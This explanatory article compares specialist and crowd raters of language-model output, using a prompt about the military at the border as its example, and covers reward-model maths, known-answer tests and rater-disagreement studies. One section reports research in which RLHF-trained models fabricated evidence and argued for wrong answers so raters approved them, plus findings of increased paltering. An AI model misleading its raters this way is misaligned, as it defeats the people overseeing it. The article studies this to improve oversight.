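# Specialist and non-specialist raters of AI output, with political content as the test case

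## What raters do in the training of language models

Companies pay raters of AI output to judge or label text written by a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Learning to predict text makes a model fluent, but its answers may still be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. Developers therefore add a stage of training in which raters compare the model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

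Many raters are crowd raters, who come from general online pools and whose knowledge of the subject nobody has tested. A specialist is a rater whom the developer chose for tested knowledge or a trained skill that the item requires. The difference matters because a model can write a polished answer about almost anything, and even a careful reader may not know enough to see what is wrong with it. Political content is a hard case because a single answer can mix claims that anyone could check, judgments on which people reasonably differ, and wording that favours one side.

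Human rating remains a large business even though AI now does much of the work of building AI. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that OpenAI has thousands of contractors who help to improve its models, and that several lost the work for using AI to do it. The rules for these contractors forbid ChatGPT, the writing aid Grammarly and AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) used leaked documents to show that people read real users' ChatGPT prompts, some containing sensitive personal details, to improve the models.

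### From one prompt to a trained model

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. One charged conservative prompt follows a claim that the country is under invasion with the question "Why don't we use the military to make our borders safer?"

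Suppose a developer uses this prompt in training and the model writes two answers, both invented here for illustration. Answer A has five confident paragraphs, adopts the prompt's word "invasion", and falsely states that federal law bars soldiers from the border. Answer B is shorter. It explains that presidents of both parties have sent troops to the border, that an 1878 law limits soldiers' role in civilian law enforcement, and that people disagree about whether a larger deployment would be wise.

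In a preference comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Raters may also give yes-or-no verdicts, rank several answers or write free comments, and the usual criteria are "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025, *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Preference comparison is common because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The record contains the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but usually not the reason for the choice. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that even the rater may not know the reason.

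Many such choices train a second model, the reward model. Developers often build it from a language model by removing the final layer, which predicts words, and putting in its place one that outputs a single number. That number is the reward, a score for one answer to one prompt. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

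P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B, r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. About 73 out of 100 raters would then be expected to choose A. Equal rewards give a P of 0.5. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because P depends only on the difference between the rewards, so a reward has no meaning on its own.

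In training, the developer knows the raters' choices and uses the formula to infer the rewards. An algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P over all the comparisons. With the rewards above, −log P is 0.31 when a rater picks A and 1.31 when a rater picks B, so a surprising choice changes the model more than an expected one. The basic formula has no term for who made the choice, so a vote for answer B has the same effect whether it comes from an immigration lawyer or a hurried non-specialist.

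The reward model can then score answers that no rater has ever seen, and the last stage depends on this. The language model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization is the best known) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises is the average reward minus a penalty:

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

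The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and τ sets its weight. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only estimates what people value, and a language model that drifts too far from its starting point can produce answers that score highly but that no reader would want. If raters often picked answers like A, the reward model would give high scores to long, confident answers, even when they contained a false legal claim as A does.

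Several newer methods change parts of this process. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, so it depends on the raters just as much. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model makes the choices that people used to make. Verifiable rewards replace judgment with an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. No such check exists for the answer about the border. Liu and colleagues treat verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback because they work only where the output can be checked objectively and do not capture qualities such as tone.

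Other kinds of professional writing have the same gap. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on people who train AI for a living, describes how chatbots built on ratings became good at sounding clever but not reliable enough to be useful. AI companies have since paid billions of dollars for professionals to write out what counts as good work. One writer in the report joined several hundred people who composed prompts, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took several hours. These written criteria supply some of the reasons that a bare comparison leaves out, but their quality is limited by the knowledge of the person writing them.

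### Training, checking a judge, and evaluation

Ratings also serve purposes outside training, such as evaluating finished models. In a common evaluation method, raters compare two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, as they do in training. If raters overlook a fault while training a reward model, their choice affects what the language model will write, whereas in evaluation it affects only a score.

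Companies stress the difference between measuring models and training them when it suits them. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that after a newspaper wrote about the raters who work on Google's Gemini, a spokesperson said their feedback helped "us measure how well our systems are working" and did not directly affect the models. Even if that is so, when a developer releases the better-scoring of two models, the raters have decided which one the public gets.

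Human ratings are also used to check an LLM judge, a language model that takes the place of a human rater. In OpenAI's test of political bias, one of the company's own models scores the answers against written instructions, and staff checked the scores with the help of reference answers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, devised a statistical procedure for deciding when such a replacement is justified, using only a modest set of items that people have labelled. Across ten datasets and six models of the time, the replacement was justified in some cases but not in others. Because the decision depends heavily on a small set of human labels, a judge that misses the false statement about the border will look reliable if the people who labelled the items all missed it too.

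### Why fluency hides faults

Checking a claim takes time, and raters often have little. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a Gemini rater who said the time allowed for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time the rater had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. The specialists in *ExpertQA* (2023), who had formal education in their field and at least three years of work in it, took an average of 13.83 minutes to assess a single question and its answer. At that pace, two answers would take almost 28 minutes. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that a 15-minute limit leaves little time to look anything up.

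Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argue in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters look for shortcuts and rely on surface properties such as fluency, because facts take more effort to check. In their data, crowd raters were also less likely to spot factual errors in assertive answers. They suspect that much of this happens because raters decide early whether an answer is good or bad, and that impression affects every later judgment of its details.

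Raters can reward a visible sign of quality, such as citations, in place of quality itself. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of people using chatbots that search the web, users favoured answers with more citations, almost regardless of whether the citations supported the text. In a statistical model of their choices, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Hou and colleagues found a different pattern in 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, who judged answers to scientific questions and had access to the sources. They preferred answers with more varied citations but fewer of them. This difference may not be due to their expertise, because the questions, the chatbots and the access to sources also differed between the studies. The effects were also small. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations, relative to the rival answer, lowered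 an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points.

What people like can also differ from what helps them. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), an experiment on styles of AI advice, participants judged whether claims were true, then read the advice and judged again. The style they liked best brought no reliable gain in accuracy, while the style that improved accuracy most ranked only in the middle for popularity.

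On a political prompt, a quick reading can leave at least four kinds of fault hidden:

- A false claim, such as the statement about federal law in answer A. It has the same grammar and tone as a true one, so only outside knowledge or a search exposes it.
- A missing fact. If answer A had dropped the legal claim and merely left out the earlier deployments, there would be no sentence to object to. The rater has to know what belongs there.
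- A loaded term. "Invasion" is in plain view, yet a rater who has just met it in the prompt, or who already talks that way, may take it for neutral description.
- A slant that shows only across many answers. An answer that gives security three paragraphs and asylum one may be a fair reply to its prompt. The same proportions in a thousand answers would be a slant, and a rater who sees one pair at a time cannot know about the other 999.

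OpenAI similarly says that its models' answers may be biased through one-sided framing or selective evidence even when each fact is correct. When it compared answers across the five wordings, it found that strongly charged liberal prompts pulled the models further from neutrality than strongly charged conservative ones did, a pattern that can't be seen in any single answer.

### Four kinds of expertise

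The obvious remedy is to hire experts, but expertise can mean several abilities, each of which catches different faults. Raters who know the subject can spot false claims and missing facts; an immigration lawyer would question answer A's account of the law. Raters trained in reading text, such as those who have practised analysing news articles, may notice that an answer states one side's view as fact and attributes the other's to "critics", even if they know little about the topic. Raters who know a community's language can recognise slogans, jokes and coded insults that outsiders read literally. Professional judgment comes from years in a job and is hard to reduce to rules. An experienced editor uses it to decide whether an answer should challenge the word "invasion" before addressing the question.

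A person can have one of these without the others. A lawyer who catches a legal error may well miss a loaded term, particularly one the lawyer also uses.

Researchers often do not make clear which ability they mean when they call someone an expert. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers on machine learning that mention experts or non-experts in their titles. In 51 of them they found no explicit criterion for who counted, and in 29 they could not work out an implied one either. The criteria they could identify were mostly a degree or certificate, a profession, or time spent in a field. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Díaz and Smith also mention rarer criteria that fit the broader division above, such as lived experience in a community, and clinical experience in a study that asked doctors to make decisions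 about sepsis patients from practice rather than from guidelines. Credentials also do not guarantee agreement. The review cites earlier work in which experts from different communities labelled the same hate-speech data in significantly different ways.

Raters also have to recognise when they need expertise. Android Authority reported that Google's contractors historically told Gemini raters to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. Most people would notice if they lacked the mathematical knowledge a prompt required, but a question about the army and the border looks like something any informed citizen can judge. A rater could follow the instruction faithfully without suspecting that answer A depends on a point of law.

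### Questions with a correct answer and questions of value

Showing that a rater missed an error requires identifying the error, which is possible for some political questions. Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and the other answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that such things can change. Zuma left office in 2018, so a rater who preferred the first answer for its brevity would be making a mistake that anyone could demonstrate.

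Another PRISM prompt asks whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that the same rater scored the same neutral answer 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could pass for balanced or for evasive, and the rater may have read it differently each time. Neither score is an error. Ghafouri and colleagues connect such cases with the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave answers with little relation to each other, as though many had no settled opinion to report. RLHF rests on the assumption that a rater has a preference and that the task captures it. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this plausible where one answer is clearly better, but much less so for judgments about values, including judgments of political neutrality.

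Most political prompts raise both questions of fact and questions of value. What the law allows soldiers to do at the border is a question of fact, and a lawyer can settle most of it. Whether earlier deployments reduced illegal crossings is also a question of fact, but the evidence may be too thin to settle it, and then two well-informed specialists can disagree even if neither has missed anything. Whether a country ought to use its army this way is a question of value, on which a lawyer's vote carries no special authority.

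Developers can still set rules for answers to questions of value. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is at fault if it presents a political opinion as its own, or covers only one side of a dispute when the user did not ask for that. A specialist can learn to apply such rules well, but they are the company's standard for good conduct. The standard is so strict that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not get a perfect score. A rater who prefers an answer that argues outright for sending in the army may have broken the rule on one-sidedness. A test of raters has to count that failing separately from overlooking the false claim about federal law.

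## Testing whether the current raters catch the faults that matter

A developer considering hiring immigration lawyers should first find out what its current raters miss. The raters may catch more than it expects, or they may miss faults for a reason that would also affect lawyers, such as lack of time. The developer can test this by giving them known-answer items, which are answers whose faults have already been identified, and counting how many of those faults they flag.

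### Building the test

The test starts with a list of faults, because raters can be good at catching one fault and very poor at catching another. For political answers, the list would include false claims, missing facts, loaded terms and breaches of the developer's own rules. Specialists should help to write it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) sorted the errors in chatbots' answers to scholarly questions into seven categories. Ten domain experts then gave unprompted comments, which covered all seven categories again. Five of them worried about statements that sound plausible but would mislead a non-expert, which is the fault that crowd raters are least likely to report.

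Each faulty answer then needs a matching copy without the fault. *ReFACT* (2025) took human-written science answers from the forum r/AskScience, used a language model to plant a subtle error in each, and had several annotators verify the result. The original and the altered copy have nearly the same length and tone, so if raters flag the altered copy more often, the planted error is the likely reason. For the prompt about the border, one copy would make answer A's false legal claim, and the other would describe the law correctly. To test for a missing fact, one copy would omit the sentence about earlier deployments. No rater should see both copies.

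The raters should judge these items under their normal time limit, pay and instructions, with the test items mixed into ordinary work. The proportion of faulty items can affect how many faults the raters miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, the true share of cancerous cells stayed at 20%, but raters missed fewer of them when half of the known-answer images, on which they got feedback, were cancerous. Rating text may not work exactly like rating images, but a test in which half the answers are faulty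 probably overstates how well raters catch faults in daily work that contains far fewer.

### Scoring it

The hit rate is the share of faulty answers that raters flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that they flag by mistake. A team needs both, since a rater who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. Suppose that two pools of raters each judge the same 1,000 answers, of which 100 are faulty (the numbers are invented):

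| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 40% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 10% |
| Faulty answers missed | 60 | 25 |
| Sound answers flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18% (40 of 220) | 45% (75 of 165) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The last row comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) applies it to people telling AI text from human text, and *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) to readers looking for biased wording. The formula is

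d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.2) is −0.84. For pool A this gives −0.25 − (−0.84), or about 0.6. For pool B it gives 0.67 − (−1.28), or about 2.0. The theory assumes that every answer arouses some degree of suspicion in the rater, that faulty answers arouse more on average, and that the rater flags whatever passes a personal threshold. Then d′ is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty and for sound answers, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the rater cannot tell them apart.

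If a manager tries to fix pool A by telling its raters to flag anything doubtful, their threshold for flagging drops but they know no more law than before. With d′ still at 0.6, pool A could match pool B's hit rate of 75% only by flagging about 53% of the sound answers, or about 480 of the 900.

Majority voting doesn't fix pool A either. If three of its raters judge each answer independently and the majority decides, false alarms fall from 20% to about 10%, but hits also fall, from 40% to about 35%. Epping and colleagues also found that when the average student missed more than half of the cancerous cells, a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

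Reward models learn from preference comparisons, not flags, but the same theory relates the two. If two answers differed only in the fault, and raters cared about nothing else, pool A would pick the sound answer in about 66% of pairs and pool B in about 92%. Pool A's choices would therefore still train the reward model to favor sound answers, but only weakly, and any preference the raters had for long or confident answers could easily outweigh this effect.

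Small tests give imprecise results. A measured hit rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way if the test has 100 faulty answers, and about 21 points if it has 20. A team that wants a separate hit rate for each fault on its list needs roughly 100 answers with that fault, which makes the test large and expensive if faulty answers are to stay as rare in it as they are in real work.

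### Polish lowers the hit rate

Tests of roughly this kind have found that crowd raters miss many errors when the writing is good. Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to answer in a cautious or an assertive tone, and told crowd raters to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then acted as the study's "experts" and checked a subset of the answers themselves, though they were not specialists in the subjects. The crowd marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers marked them in 20.3%. For cautious answers the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%, and for assertive ones 2.2% and 24.6%.

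These figures give only a rough upper limit on the errors the crowd caught, because they don't show whether it flagged the right answers. Even if every flag was correct, the crowd caught about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers, just over half in cautious answers and about a tenth in assertive ones. Inattention is a poor explanation, because when the researchers slipped in answers that belonged to a different prompt, raters marked them down more than 97% of the time. Many companies screen raters with attention checks like this one, and raters can evidently pass them while missing most factual errors.

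For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, grammar and number of factual errors, and then edited the results by hand. Raters compared the versions in pairs, and their choices were converted into Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. A larger gap between two ratings means that raters prefer the higher-rated type of answer more often. The 377 crowd raters put long answers with several major errors (1025) above short correct ones (970), which is equivalent to choosing the faulty answer about 58% of the time. A group of 20 people with master's degrees rated the short correct answers much higher than the long faulty ones, at 1029 against 892.

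The graduates had no special knowledge of the subjects, and the questions did not require any. One faulty answer, for example, recommended ten cups of coffee a day against stress. The graduates probably read more carefully than the crowd, so the crowd's apparent lack of expertise may partly be a lack of care. Asking the crowd to rate accuracy separately did not help. It gave short correct answers and short answers with major errors almost the same accuracy ratings. A developer can check whether its raters lack expertise or care by giving some of them the same items with no time limit and better pay. If they then catch an acceptable share of the faults, the developer does not need specialists.

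### When training makes faults harder to see

The faults may also change as a model learns what its raters accept. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged the answers of small language models before and after RLHF. In a reading task, the model answered a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words) and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments.

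The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier study and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. For programming, the model being trained was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, a stand-in for a hurried human check.

Their main measure, the "false positive rate", is the share of wrong answers that raters approved. If the task is to find faults, approving a wrong answer is a miss, so the hit rate is 100% minus their figure:

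| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved, before → after RLHF | Hit rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The paper's headline increases of 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming are therefore percentage points. The models hardly became more accurate. Leniency alone does not explain the increases, at least in the first reading setup, where the raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The raters also kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF and spending slightly longer on the programs afterwards. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers,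 and their faulty programs often passed every test that the raters wrote.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) later examined the code and traced much of the effect to the training setup. The setup cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information by design, since human judges often have limited information too. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, along with a newer model and other changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only the Chatbot Arena setup and did not repeat the human study.

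Their critique badly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it doesn't change the result for the human raters. Experienced readers, paid to be right, missed about two thirds of the wrong answers when the arguments were good. How the arguments came to be good hardly matters to a developer testing its raters. The three-minute limit is a bigger reservation, because most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read such a passage. The study is therefore better evidence about haste than about missing knowledge.

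Some separate evidence supports the worry that raters miss faults that matter. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised users' satisfaction but also made misleading language more common. On political prompts, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, by 4.1%. Checking only for false claims would not catch either fault.

### Knowledge that a search does not supply

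GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be "Google-proof", comes closest to separating the effect of knowledge from that of effort. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-specialists scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, after spending more than 30 minutes on average with free use of the web. Specialists who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% not counting slips they recognised afterwards.

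More time would not have closed that gap. But the question writers set out to create it, and the participants had to work out an answer, which is often harder than checking one. Much of what a rater needs for the border prompt, such as what the 1878 law says, is easy to look up. The gap for political facts is probably much smaller, though a developer cannot estimate its size from GPQA.

Language models have since overtaken the specialists on such questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45% on the 198 hardest questions, and the company has stopped running the test because scores have saturated. The specialists' 65% comes from a wider set of questions, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the models are clearly ahead. A similar shift took about half a year in medicine. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*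 reports that on OpenAI's HealthBench, doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, but models from April 2025 outscored the doctors without any help.

A specialist may still catch errors that a model misses. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models looked for errors in the statistics and results of cancer research papers. GPT-5 found three errors that the human evaluator had missed, but only one of the four that the human had found. The counts are tiny, but a second reader who misses different errors is worth having even if that reader is weaker overall.

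Developers should base the answer key on documents, such as the text of the statute or the order that sent the troops, because a specialist's word is not enough to settle an answer. Specialists and any LLM judge should take the same test and be scored on the same two rates. Assistance, such as debate between models, may raise people's hit rates.

Better models also make the raters' job harder. Suppose faulty answers fall from 100 in 1,000 to 10. With the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, Pool B would catch seven or eight of them and wrongly flag 99 sound answers, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. If raters also grow less watchful when faults are rare, as the students did with the blood cells, the results would be worse than this.

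### How such a test can mislead

Planted faults are often too easy. Most people can spot an error like "ten cups of coffee a day" without training, so raters who catch it may still miss a wrong date or a law described too broadly. Having a language model write the errors is cheap but may not solve this. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites an earlier project that used only human-written errors because model-written ones were systematically different. In the paper's own blind comparison on 20 questions, evaluators rated a model's planted errors about as highly as a human expert's, though the sample gave only moderate statistical power.

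An alternative is to collect real errors from the model's own answers. These have the right style, but the collection includes only errors that somebody noticed, so hit rates on it will be too high. A sensible test uses both sources and reports the results separately.

Raters who know they are being tested will try harder. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked AI output more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time available and their interest in the task. One admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing. An announced test with a bonus measures raters' best work, but the reward model learns from their everyday work. Hidden test items come closer to measuring that everyday work, provided raters cannot recognise them.

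Asking raters how sure they are, or why they chose as they did, is no substitute for testing them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and explain the choice, but in some trials secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of those trials. Many justified a choice they had not made, and one praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors. A good written reason is therefore weak evidence that the rater checked anything.

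The known answers may be wrong. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* disputed that share of the chemistry and biology answers in a well-known set of specialist-level questions. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the questions, reviewed those on biology, chemistry and health and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. If 18% of the supposedly faulty answers in the earlier example were actually sound, pool B's measured hit rate would drop from 75% to about 63%, and pool A's only from 40% to about 36%. Errors in the answer key therefore lower the better raters' scores most and make specialists look less worth their cost. The developer can drop every item on which its specialists disagree, but those are often the hardest items, so the remaining test will be easier than the actual work.

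## How specialists and crowds judge the same items

A test with known answers shows which faults the current raters miss. Before paying for specialists, a team also needs to know whether specialists would label its ordinary items differently, and whether the difference would change what it does with the labels. The most direct evidence comes from studies in which specialists and non-specialists rated the same material.

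Specialists and crowds can disagree about an item by chance, since the same person might answer differently on another day. They can also disagree because they want different things from a text, or because one group knows something the other does not. Specialists are right and the crowd wrong only when the specialists know more, and showing this requires checking the answer against something other than the specialists' opinion.

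### Preference comparisons of chatbot answers

MultiPref, a public dataset from 2024, contains 10,461 preference comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd raters and two screened specialists judged each comparison on a five-point scale. Jha (2026) used the dataset in *Whose Gold?* to measure how often the two groups pick different answers.

The two specialists disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, and a pool of two has no majority when its members disagree. Results for the whole dataset therefore depend heavily on how the analyst treats split pairs. If every split counts as a tie, the pools pick opposite winners in 2.5% of comparisons. If splits go to the first answer, they do so in 29.8%.

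Jha's main analysis keeps only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd raters agreed with each other and the two specialists agreed with each other. The specialists' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons, which is 2.5% of the full dataset. On the other 14.4%, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

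Chance alone could produce differences almost this large. Suppose specialists and crowd raters were interchangeable, and on every comparison each rater had a 66% chance of picking the more popular answer, a 17% chance of picking the other one and a 17% chance of calling a tie. Two raters would then disagree about 51% of the time, about as often as MultiPref's specialists did. When the two specialists agreed with each other and the two crowd raters did too, the pairs would still give different labels in about 21% of cases and pick opposite winners in about 10%. These figures would be somewhat lower for real comparisons, which vary in difficulty, but they are close enough to the observed 23.6% and 9.2% that Jha's headline result is weak evidence that the pools apply different standards. A stronger test would also compare two pairs of raters from the same pool, but that requires four raters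 per pool and MultiPref has two.

Jha's other dataset, MT-Bench, is a further reason for caution. This set of chatbot questions from 2023 includes comparisons that both the benchmark's creators and recruited experts judged. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels in 30.5% of cases and chose opposite winners in 8.5%. Neither group was a crowd, so differences this large can arise without a gap in expertise.

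Using more raters per item reduces the effect of chance. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, several crowd raters labelled each item, and a domain expert then relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The average agreement coefficient, on which 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, was 0.65 between the expert and a single crowd rater and 0.47 between two crowd raters. One expert and 120 items are limited evidence, and an error shared by everyone would look like agreement. Still, a team that got this result would have little reason to pay specialists for that task.

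### When a different pool changes the result

Some uses of ratings depend more than others on who the raters are. Jha ranked MultiPref's six models by how often they won, and got the same order from the specialists' labels as from the crowd's. Many of the disagreements had cancelled out. MT-Bench's six models also kept their order.

Part of the reason is that most of the models were far enough apart. Changing the pool moved the win rates of MultiPref's models by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbours in the ranking swap places if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. That difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and Jha assumes that it follows a bell curve, which gives

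P(swap) = 1 − Φ(gap / 2.6)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. The closest pair was 0.8 points apart, so it had a 38% chance of swapping and happened not to.

Jha estimates what would happen in a longer ranking by spreading more models evenly over the same range of about 20 points. With ten models, neighbours would be 2.2 points apart, and each of the nine neighbouring pairs would have a 19.9% chance of swapping places. The chance of at least one swap would be 1 − 0.801⁹, or 0.86. With twenty models, it would be over 0.999.

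These figures are rough because they extrapolate from six models and some of the measured shift is due to chance. The formula gives 0.28 for six evenly spaced models, and Jha takes this as confirmed because resampling the real comparisons also displaced a model 28% of the time. But the real models were unevenly spaced, with gaps of 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, for which the same formula gives about 0.6. There is little reason to trust the exact probability of 0.86, but we can safely expect closely matched models to change places sometimes when the raters change.

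A developer choosing between two models may get the same winner from specialists as from a crowd if one model is clearly better. But a reward model learns from individual comparisons, so agreement on the ranking is weaker evidence that either pool would be suitable for training one. Jha suspects that disagreement between the pools carries over into reward models but did not train one.

### Which people an LLM judge agrees with

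Jha tested three open-weight LLMs, which anyone can download and run, as judges. Each judged 2,500 MultiPref comparisons twice, once with the answers in each order. The table covers the comparisons on which the judge made the same choice both times.

| LLM judge | Agreement with specialists | Agreement with crowd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
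| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

If the two pools were interchangeable, a judge should agree with both equally often. The judges consistently agreed more with the crowd, which is better evidence of a real difference between the pools than the 23.6% is. The pools may differ in what they value, but a judge could also match the specialists less often because the specialists split more often or called more ties. When Jha included the comparisons on which the judges were inconsistent, the differences in agreement shrank to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three were no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

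Swapping the order of the answers also reversed the judges' choices in 23.7% to 44.6% of comparisons. When only the required reply format changed, one judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts just 47.2% of the time. Jha suggests that the judges may resemble crowds because crowd raters supplied much of their training data, but could not check this.

When specialists and crowds disagree, language models' ratings are not always closer to the crowd's. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes conversations in which both the models' and the experts' ratings differed sharply from the crowd's. One crowd rater, for instance, treated "I reconnected with an old friend" as communication about feelings. A team that validates an LLM judge should report whose labels it used, and should use specialists' labels if it wants the judge to stand in for specialists.

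### Literary writing

The two groups split most sharply over the quality of creative writing, which can't be checked against a reference book. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words written in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three language models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) worked from the same instructions. Readers then saw a human passage beside an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. Three of the trained writers and 19 general readers judged each pair. The 516 general readers had college degrees and came from a crowdsourcing site.

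The study gives its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so something with a probability of 75% has odds of 3. Here the odds ratio is the odds that readers choose the AI passage, divided by the odds that they choose the human one. Choosing one passage means rejecting the other, so if p is the probability of choosing the AI passage,

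odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means raters preferred the human passage. The trained writers' ratio for quality was 0.13, so they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. The general readers' ratio was 1.82, so they chose it about 57% of the time.

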